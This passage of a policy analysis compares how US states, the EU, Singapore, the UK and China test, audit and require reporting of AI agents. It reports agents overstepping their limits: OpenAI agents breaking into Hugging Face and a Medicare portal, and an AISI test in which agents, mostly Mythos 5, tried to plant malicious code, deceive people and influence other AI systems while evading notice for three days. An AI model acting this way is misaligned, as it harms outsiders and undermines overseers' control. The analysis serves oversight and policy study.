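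The software company in the example has no duties under these laws because it didn't train the model. In California and New York, it would still have none if it fine-tuned the model (trained it further) for hotel work. Under those states' laws, a frontier developer must itself have used the required computing power, and fine-tuning might take 10²² operations, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The wording in Illinois leaves more room to argue that the original training counts too. The hotel group, which only uses the agent, has no duties in any of the three states.

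Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only risks that arise from a model helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A developer could therefore comply without testing how often its model makes smaller errors, such as deleting the wrong records.

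Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer's framework must also describe its approach to using them, but the wording does not clearly require the developer to hire any.

Large developers must also send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. This requirement matters for agents because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during testing or training.

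### Which failures a developer must report

The three laws require frontier developers, including those with less than $500 million in revenue, to report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and a person is injured or killed as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
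- Loss of control of a model injures or kills someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

The hotel group's loss fits none of these. The profiles might count as property, since the laws include intangible property, but they are worth far less than $1 billion. The fourth kind would not apply even if the agent had lied to the hotel group about the deletion, because it requires the model to deceive its developer.

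If the same agent made a more serious error, such as deleting a hospital's allergy records, and a patient died, the model's developer might have to report it as a loss of control, a term the laws don't define. But the developer would first have to learn of the death, and these laws don't require the hospital or the software company to tell the developer.

New York's governor foresaw part of this problem in her December 2025 signing text, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If an incident involved a model that an unaffiliated company had modified, the text allowed the developer to describe the limits of its knowledge in its report. The amended law, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause. It still requires developers to report incidents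 "pertaining to" their models, which could include a model inside another company's agent.

There is no sign that the Hugging Face break-in caused damage near $1 billion or hurt anyone. It would therefore count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the sense of the fourth kind, and whether they did is debatable.

The states' reporting deadlines differ more than their definitions. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Pozza, Scott and White call this a marked departure from the Californian law. In all three states, developers must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police.

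None of these deadlines requires a developer to search its old records. Developers send the reports to government bodies rather than to the organisation that was harmed. A developer could comply with all three laws and still leave an organisation such as Services Australia unaware that an agent had entered its systems.

The public will learn little about individual cases. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the states will publish only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A hotel group choosing an agent won't be able to tell which model was involved in an incident from these summaries.

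In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no penalty under these provisions if they don't.

### What an Illinois auditor will examine

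Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the American law firm Skadden, reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has followed its framework and met the law's publication requirements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. An auditor who studied how OpenAI's leaders handled alerts might have found a weakness there before the Hugging Face break-in.

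To protect the auditor's independence, the law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and from making payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents but may have to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

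Even so, these audits will reveal little about the agent in the hotel example. The auditor examines the developer's compliance rather than each product, and doesn't have to run the model. The auditor can check that a test for help with biological weapons took place if the developer's framework includes one, but a developer whose framework doesn't cover unauthorised deletions can pass without anyone measuring them. The software company, which chose the agent's tools and permissions, doesn't need an audit.

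The law also sets no deadline for completing the first audit, so a developer that hires its auditor early in 2028 might publish the findings late that year or in 2029.

### California's rules for auditors

California, by contrast, has regulated auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives as 9 September 2026.

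SB 813 creates an official status for AI auditors, called "independent verification organisation". By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status, covering expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies under review. But under section 8898.4, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, also calls the framework voluntary.

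AB 1405 adds a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set it up by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered" audit, which checks the controls an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor with an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement of a company can't audit that company. The public can report misconduct.

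Unlike the frontier laws, these two cover AI systems of any size, so the software company could ask a verification organisation to assess its hotel agent. One reason to do so is that, if the hotel group sued, a court could consider an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 as evidence, though not conclusive evidence. An assessor could also examine whether the agent needs permission to delete records, which matters more to a hotel than the model's knowledge of biology.

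Illinois will require audits a year before California has to open its register, and the Illinois law doesn't create one. So in 2028, developers will have to judge for themselves whether an auditor has the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires.

### Federal standards and voluntary promises

No federal law imposes comparable duties. In early 2026 CAISI, the testing centre of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public how to secure agents and announced an initiative on agent standards. NIST's AI standards are voluntary, but they could gain some force through state law. Large developers have to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards, so an Illinois auditor could check whether a developer had kept a promise to follow a NIST agent standard.

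Pozza and colleagues note that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to promote a single federal law instead of a patchwork of state ones. All three states let developers meet their incident-reporting requirements by following an equivalent federal rule, but Illinois would accept one only if it also required independent audits.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord could lead to outside audits before Illinois requires them, but it is not legally enforceable and does not cover the many companies that build agents on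 the signatories' models.

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise earlier that month. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

An embedded evaluator could see problems that an annual auditor would only read about months later. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in arrived after the event, but someone working inside OpenAI in June might have questioned the decision to let the cybersecurity test continue. The public would benefit most if evaluators could publish their findings without the company's approval and keep their positions after reporting something embarrassing. Neither company has a legal duty to keep its pledge.

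### Europe's rules for model developers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses of AI. The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, though models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 requires model developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. The software company in the hotel example should therefore receive documentation on the model, but Article 53 doesn't require the company to pass anything on to the hotel group. None of the three American state laws requires documentation specifically for companies that build on models.

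Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

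The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It also asks developers to use independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. This comes closer to a required outside test than anything in California or New York, but the code doesn't call for yearly audits of every company.

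A builder can become a model developer under the Act by changing a model substantially. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a change as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Few companies that fine-tune a model to handle hotel bookings would use nearly that much.

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

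### High-risk duties wait until 2027 and 2028

The AI Act's detailed duties for finished systems, including agents, apply only to high-risk uses. These include hiring, credit scoring, exams, and safety components in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, sixteen months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned.

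An agent that merges guest profiles is not on the list, so the delay does not affect the hotel group. If the software company also sells an agent that screens job applicants, then from December 2027 it will have to manage that agent's risks, test it, build in human oversight and make sure it keeps logs. For most listed uses, the company can assess its own compliance without an outside auditor.

If the screening agent causes a serious incident, an employer that notices must immediately inform the software company and the authorities. The software company must report it within fifteen days, or sooner if someone dies. These duties apply to both the builder and the user of an agent, even when the underlying model belongs to another company.

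A customer can also take over the builder's duties. If an employer adapts a general office agent to rank job applicants, Article 25 treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system and requires it to test the system. This could surprise companies that use platforms such as HubSpot's Breeze, where a few written instructions are enough to change an agent's task.

### Who must report the deleted records

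The table applies each law to the hotel group's 40,000 lost profiles, assuming that it is fully in effect.

| Law | Who must have tested what | Who must report the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | The model's developer, for catastrophic risks | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | The model's developer, for catastrophic risks, with an annual outside audit of compliance | Nobody |
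| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody, though the software company may volunteer for an assessment | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, model rules | The model's developer, for systemic risks | Possibly the model's developer, if it learns of the deletion and the incident is serious |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Nobody, because the use is not high-risk | Nobody |
| EU data-protection law | The hotel group and the software company, for the security of personal data | The hotel group, unless the deletion is unlikely to put guests at risk |

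The entry for the EU's model rules is uncertain because someone could argue that the deletion was a serious incident. The Act's definition includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. A developer would probably reply that a hotel's lost bookings aren't serious enough. In any case, Article 55 doesn't require the hotel group or the software company to tell the developer what happened.

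The clearest duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, which has applied since 2018. It defines a personal data breach to include accidental destruction or loss, so a breach does not require theft or hacking. The hotel group would have 72 hours after becoming aware of the deletion to notify the data-protection authority, unless the loss was unlikely to put guests' rights at risk. If the software company handles the data on the hotel group's behalf, it must tell the hotel group about the breach without undue delay.

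If staff restored every profile from a backup within an hour, the hotel group might only need to record the breach internally. If the profiles contained the only record of guests' medical needs, the group would have to notify the authority and perhaps the guests. The GDPR also requires the ability to restore lost data and regular tests of security measures. A hotel group that rehearsed a recovery from backup would meet part of that duty without testing the agent.

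California's general data-breach law is much less likely to apply when an agent erases guest profiles without sending them to anyone, because the law concerns the unauthorised acquisition of data.

A GDPR report can help the guests, but it may do little to make the agent safer. The data-protection authority would learn what happened to the profiles, but not necessarily which model the agent used or why it made the error. The authority has no general duty to pass the details to the AI Office or to other hotels that use the same agent.

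### The case for waiting and the cost of it

Supporters of the EU's delay argue that companies couldn't have met the original deadline properly. The high-risk rules require systems to be accurate and robust, but European standards bodies had fallen behind on the technical standards that would specify how to test for these qualities. Without those standards, a small company could pay for an assessment in 2026 and find a year later that it had tested for the wrong things. Large companies can absorb that cost more easily, so an early deadline could have favoured them.

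A similar argument applies in the United States, where auditors are in short supply. California has until 2028 to decide what makes an AI auditor competent. An audit by someone who doesn't understand agents could do harm by giving buyers false confidence. Skadden also points out that the later start in Illinois gives developers time to build compliance programmes and combine them with those for California and New York.

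Companies are likely to keep expanding their use of agents during the EU's main sixteen-month delay. Some systems may escape the rules for longer because Article 111 of the AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. A builder that releases its hiring agent in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. Frequent updates may eventually bring many agents under the rules, but the exemption gives builders a reason to release products before the deadline.

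The lack of standards and auditors is a good reason to postpone audits and formal assessments, but a weak one for postponing incident reports. A company doesn't need a finished test standard to report which agent it used, what the agent deleted and whether anyone could restore it. Illinois's incident-reporting duty has no separate start date, so it should apply from January 2027, a year before the audits. The EU's high-risk rules put reporting on the same delayed timetable as testing, even though early reports would help standards writers decide what to test.

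## Singapore's guidance and the United Kingdom's state testing

Singapore advises companies on how to control and test their own AI agents, while in the United Kingdom a state institute tests some of the most advanced models. Companies take part voluntarily in both countries.

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes it as the first framework in the world to give companies a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. IMDA, which wrote the framework, revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. The framework is for companies that build their own agents and those that buy them.

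### Limits on what an agent can reach

IMDA advises a company to decide first whether a task needs an agent, because software that follows fixed rules may do it better. If the company uses an agent, it should give it only the tools and data the task requires. For example, the invoice agent could read orders and invoices but have no access to salary files.

IMDA prefers software-enforced limits over limits written in the agent's instructions. An agent may misread an instruction never to change a supplier's bank details, but it can't change them if the accounting system blocks the change. IMDA also recommends giving each agent no more authority than the person who authorises it, and its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department. The company could then tell from its records which payments the agent had made. Comet's actions, by contrast, can look like those of the employee whose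 accounts it uses.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might set these limits. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, uses an agent for its staff's IT requests. The company sorted them by how much damage a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly checks a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it suggests a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. China's Implementation Opinions call for dividing decisions into three similar groups but don't specify which actions belong in each.

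### Who remains responsible

Under IMDA's framework, companies that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA suggests that senior managers decide which uses to permit, product teams test and monitor the agent, security teams look for ways to attack it, and users report faults. A company that buys an agent should settle in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If the vendor can't provide adequate logs or access controls, IMDA advises the company to consider another product or restrict what the agent can reach.

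The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. But people tend to trust a system that has worked well before, as Summer Yue did after her agent had spent weeks on a test inbox. IMDA therefore suggests measuring how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. If a bookkeeper approves 300 payments in ten minutes, she can't be reading the invoices. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may be making few mistakes. The company could test whether she is checking the invoices by adding forged ones and counting how many she catches.

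### Testing, release and information for users

IMDA wants companies to check each step of an agent's work, test agents together if they will work together, and run these tests in conditions close to real use. Companies should then release the agent gradually, log its actions and set alerts for suspicious behaviour. They should review the agent again if its model or tools change.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, followed this approach with programming agents. In October 2025 it gave its own staff two of them for use on lower-risk systems, but blocked the agents from using MCP, a common standard, to connect to outside tools. During this first phase, it prepared central logging and a list of approved connections. The next phase extends access to other agencies and later to contractors.

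IMDA advises companies to tell people at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, and to explain what the agent may do, how it uses personal data and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who work with agents need training in common failures and enough practice to do essential work without them. A bookkeeper who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for two years may struggle to take over when the agent stops working.

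### Little evidence of how many companies follow the advice

Companies don't have to follow the framework, but they remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA has published case studies from companies including the bank OCBC, Tencent and Workday. The case studies show that some large organisations use the kinds of controls IMDA recommends, but not how common those controls are. Companies volunteer their examples, and those with poor controls have little reason to do so. The companies that commented on the first version of the framework may not follow all of its advice either.

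The framework's test results are also limited. In the trial by Google and government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details. It included them in "a significant number of cases", but the framework gives no percentage. The consultancy Knovel tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments Limited would reveal information to staff who weren't authorised to see it. Knovel used seven accounts across four areas of the business and tried, for instance, to get hotel revenue through an account limited to property data. The framework doesn't report how often the agent leaked information.

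MDDI said in January that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agents. A shared procedure would make vendors' results easier to compare. Singapore has also worked on test methods with other countries. It led a joint exercise on data leaks and fraud by agents, while the UK led one on cybersecurity. The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing, so it gives little guidance on which agent to buy.

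### How the AI Security Institute tests agents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies what advanced models can do and how they might cause harm. For its cybersecurity tests, AISI gives a model tools and a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The model then works as an agent over many steps. AISI often switches off the developer's misuse filters to measure the most that a skilled attacker could do with the model.

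AISI publishes some results by model name. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so a real company might have stopped either model earlier.

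These results measure ability, but AISI also studies whether models break the rules of a task. Its research suggests that such cheating could become harder to detect as models improve, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

### Access that others can withdraw

AISI depends on developers to give it models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do so under voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*. In August, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

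That access became less certain within weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI had still been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a letter from its director to a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

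The White House reversed its position in October after Narayan lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The announcement did not name every model under test, so outsiders can't tell which models AISI has examined but not published results for.

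### The test of 25 to 28 July

One of AISI's tests went wrong in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, some of them directed at real people and organisations.

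Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Agents tried to get malicious code into public software, deceive people into helping them, and influence other AI systems. They also left material online that later agents found and used. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several attempts came close to succeeding.

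The table shows the runs by model. The figures for affected Mythos 5 runs and for the other five models are differences between AISI's published numbers.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall share of 8% partly reflects how often AISI ran each model. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. The clean results for the other five models do not show that they are safe. Those models had about nine runs each on average, and a model that misbehaves in one run in ten has a 39% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

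These percentages don't estimate how often a company's agent would behave this way, because AISI had asked the agents to solve a hacking challenge, with filters off and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. An agent that processes invoices with its usual safeguards on would presumably attack outsiders much less often, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

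The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. Agents in everyday use also face impossible tasks. If a manager tells the invoice agent to match every payment to an order and one order doesn't exist, the company needs to know whether the agent will ask for help or invent an order. AISI's test doesn't show which it would do, but the results are a good reason for the company to include such a case in its own tests.

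Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. But the technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, does not settle how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI notified GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, before publishing its account. According to Cyber Daily, it published the account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. By comparison, the public waited 97 days to learn of OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal.

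The behaviour went unnoticed for three days because AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the agents during the test. AISI has since begun to add real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and is searching its past tests for similar behaviour. METR is due to conduct an independent review, although AISI had not settled the review's scope when it published the report.

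### A country without a law on frontier AI

The UK has no general AI law and no law specifically for developers of frontier models. The government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation for the most powerful models, but had published no bill 20 months later, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026). At least 13 regulators deal with AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

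In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill to address the "scale and seriousness" of threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The committee's inquiry had covered both the development and the use of AI (UK Parliament, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*). A law with that scope could apply to a company whose agent unfairly rejects job applicants, while a law about catastrophic risks from frontier models probably would not.

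The government has instead proposed changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, replied that the plans contained no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that any reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services. A hospital might then have to report an agent's failure, while the agent's developer would not.

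Some members of the House of Lords wanted the bill to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI and on a single cyber regulator, an idea the government was rejecting in early October. A legal right to test models before release would make AISI less dependent on developers' goodwill, but it might not help if the US government ordered an American company to withhold a model.

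### What tests of a few models say about the agents in use

AISI's work can make many products safer, because almost all the agents in the AI Agent Index run on three families of models. If AISI finds a weakness in one of these models and the developer fixes it, companies using agents built on that model benefit without running their own tests.

AISI's results are a much weaker guide to the risks of any particular agent, which also depend on its tools and permissions. AISI chooses its own tools and removes safeguards to find the worst a model could do, so an alarming result in a hacking test doesn't show that the same model is unsafe in an agent that can only read invoices.

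IMDA advises companies to test the whole agent in realistic conditions, which AISI does not do. But nobody checks whether companies follow this advice, and a small firm may not have the staff to run thousands of test cases. A government tester could do some of this work for everyone. For example, it might send the same forged invoices to the ten best-selling accounting agents, using the settings their vendors supply, and publish the number of wrong payments by product name.

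## The countries compared, and four readings of the gap

As of December 2026, China, the United States, the European Union, Singapore and the United Kingdom all lack at least some of the five checks on AI agents. None of them has an AI rule that clearly requires the company in the invoice example to test its agent, have it audited or report the agent's mistakes.

In the table, "in force" means a legal duty that already applies, and "planned" means one that an authority or legislature has announced but that doesn't apply yet. "Voluntary" means the check exists but companies can decline it, and "not found" means there is no public sign of it. The last row covers only duties written for AI, though general data-protection and cybersecurity laws can also require companies to report some agent failures.

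| Check | China | United States | European Union | Singapore | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guidance on agents | Voluntary | Planned | Not found | Voluntary | Not found |
| 2. A test method specific to agents | Voluntary; national standard planned | Voluntary | Not found | Planned | Voluntary |
| 3. Published results from an independent tester | Voluntary, mostly anonymous | Voluntary | Not found | Voluntary, without failure rates | Voluntary, by model name |
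| 4. A required audit | In force for phones, tablets and wearables with a built-in agent | Planned in Illinois for the largest developers | Planned for some high-risk uses | Not found | Not found |
| 5. A duty to report failures | Voluntary, through a guide | In force in California for frontier developers' gravest incidents | In force for the most capable models; planned for high-risk uses | Not found | Planned |

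China is the only one of the five with something already operating in every row, but its agents aren't necessarily the best checked. Britain's AISI publishes test results for named models, while most of CAICT's results are anonymous. The EU's column looks the emptiest because the AI Act regulates models and uses of AI without singling out agents, but the Act does impose binding duties on model developers, backed by large fines. The American testing entries rest partly on private work, such as Trail of Bits' attack on Comet.

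Countries with identical entries can also take different approaches. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) describes China's policy as top-down because the authorities chose nineteen uses to promote. It describes Singapore's framework as bottom-up because a company there starts with its own task and decides how much to let an agent do.

### China's required check on phones

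On 6 November 2026, MIIT published a notice on phones, tablets and wearables sold with a preinstalled agent. Such devices already have to pass a test before connecting to the public network. IT之家 reports that, under the notice, the test must also examine how the agent works with the device. Developers must manage the agent's permissions, data security and performance of tasks, and the device must be assessed for whether fraudsters could exploit it.

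The notice also requires a manufacturer that upgrades an agent to send MIIT a plan and then a report. The manufacturer can formally offer the new service only after MIIT has had experts review it. This addresses a common weakness of one-off tests, whose results stop applying when the product changes. But the notice doesn't appear to cover OpenClaw on a laptop or an invoice agent on a company's server.

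A general audit of agents is further off in China. In July, Liu Xiangang, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that standards for auditing agents were among the next gaps to fill, according to Xinhua. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether those standards will be mandatory. An audit standard only sets out what auditors should check, so someone would still have to require the audit.

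### How long the response to OpenClaw took

China's first official warning about OpenClaw came 73 days after Peter Steinberger published the software, but only 6 days after he renamed it OpenClaw. The table shows how many days after each of these dates four Chinese responses came.

| Response | Date | Days from publication on 24 November 2025 | Days from renaming on 30 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
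| MIIT's first warning | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 6 |
| Implementation Opinions | 8 May 2026 | 165 | 98 |
| TC260's final guide | 1 July 2026 | 219 | 152 |
| Mandatory standard due | About 27 December 2027 | About 763 | About 696 |

The last date comes from an order by China's national standards administration, 国家标准委 (2026), which approved the project on 27 June 2026 and allowed 18 months to produce the standard. Companies may not have to comply until later.

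Regulators look slow if the count starts in November, but that includes weeks when few people had heard of the software. MIIT's response seems almost immediate when counted from the renaming, though a new name doesn't mark the start of use either. The ministry issued its warning several weeks before the queues in March, so by that measure it was early.

The conclusion changes again if the subject is agents in general. The State Council set its adoption target for agents and smart devices in August 2025, so China had promoted agents for more than eight months before it issued a national policy on their safe use. But the China Software Industry Association published a voluntary standard on the security of agents' actions, *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), on 10 October 2025, 45 days before OpenClaw was published.

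The same steps are harder to date for the United States. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared on 8 January, 45 days after OpenClaw's publication and 22 days before its renaming. It preceded MIIT's warning, but NIST was asking the public about agents in general and gave OpenClaw's users no advice. A federal warning about OpenClaw and a national policy comparable to the Implementation Opinions both count as "not found", so their delays can't be calculated.

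A fairer comparison would start from the same level of use in each country, such as the month when one firm in ten had an agent doing regular work, and end with the same kind of response, such as the first compulsory test. Existing adoption surveys can't supply the starting date.

### Adoption outruns even a fast regulator

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argued in March that adoption was outpacing Chinese regulators, though she wasn't accusing them of being slow. If even quick regulators fall behind, slower ones should do worse. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Bloomberg, as The Star reported, that every government has this problem because a rule "could be out of date before the ink is dry". Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face went further and told The Wire China that regulation always lags behind technology and "may never be enough".

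China's timetable supports this reading. The 70% target for agents and smart devices is for 2027, and the mandatory standard is due at the end of that year. If both go to plan, most of the intended growth will have happened before the standard is finished. A Chinese newspaper article on the standard's approval, which Xinhua carried, acknowledged that agents had improved and spread through industry faster than expected.

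However, companies have reason to be careful even without a rule written for agents. Chinese lawyers writing on Mondaq describe a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but issues refunds because its permissions are too broad. They warn that such errors could expose the company to claims for damages and breach of contract, and to penalties under data law. Officials can also act before a standard is ready. The central government's restriction on state employers came one day after CNCERT's alert.

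Sheehan's argument is also a reason not to rush, since a standard written hurriedly in March might already be obsolete. China's standards administration tries to avoid this by issuing guidance first and making parts of it mandatory after trials. According to SESEC, the administration plans to do this with the identity codes for agents.

The best evidence on Schaefer's reading would be the number of companies running agents that no outsider has tested. If that number fell during 2027 while overall use kept rising, assurance would be catching up. A survey like Shaqiu's could measure it by adding one question about outside testing.

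### China is quick, and ahead in places

The mandatory standard that Brian Tse of Concordia AI calls a world first is still being drafted. China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT are leading the work, and the standard is meant to cover agents offered to the public. According to Xinhua, the drafters aim to turn broad safety limits into requirements that testers can check, which would give regulators a legal basis for deciding which products may enter the market. China Mobile's researchers have already tried their own security benchmark on OpenClaw, so the drafters have at least one method to start from.

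China has also moved early to regulate what agents may do inside other companies' apps. According to OhmyNews' *국가 표준 신원코드, 휴대폰 출고 단계부터 심는다*, ByteDance's Doubao phone was blocked in December 2025 when it tried to operate WeChat and Alipay by reading the screen and imitating a user's taps. MIIT's November notice forbids agents from operating an app unless the app's developer has agreed by electronic signature.

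The OhmyNews commentary contrasts this with South Korea, which it describes as having no common industry rules for agents. Pickle, a Korean agent, works by taking users' names and passwords for shopping and government websites. Its maker apologised after the agent made phone calls without prior approval and, in some, didn't disclose that it was an AI. A signed-consent rule like China's would have given app developers a say before an agent entered their services, but it wouldn't have prevented the phone calls.

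Tse's claim is compatible with Schaefer's, because a government can be ahead of other governments on AI safety and still lag behind adoption in its own country. Tse himself told The Wire China that spreading AI through the economy is China's core strategy. He has inside knowledge of the standards system, but he isn't a detached observer. AI Safety in China reports that Concordia AI belongs to the AI safety working group of TC260, the committee responsible for the mandatory standard.

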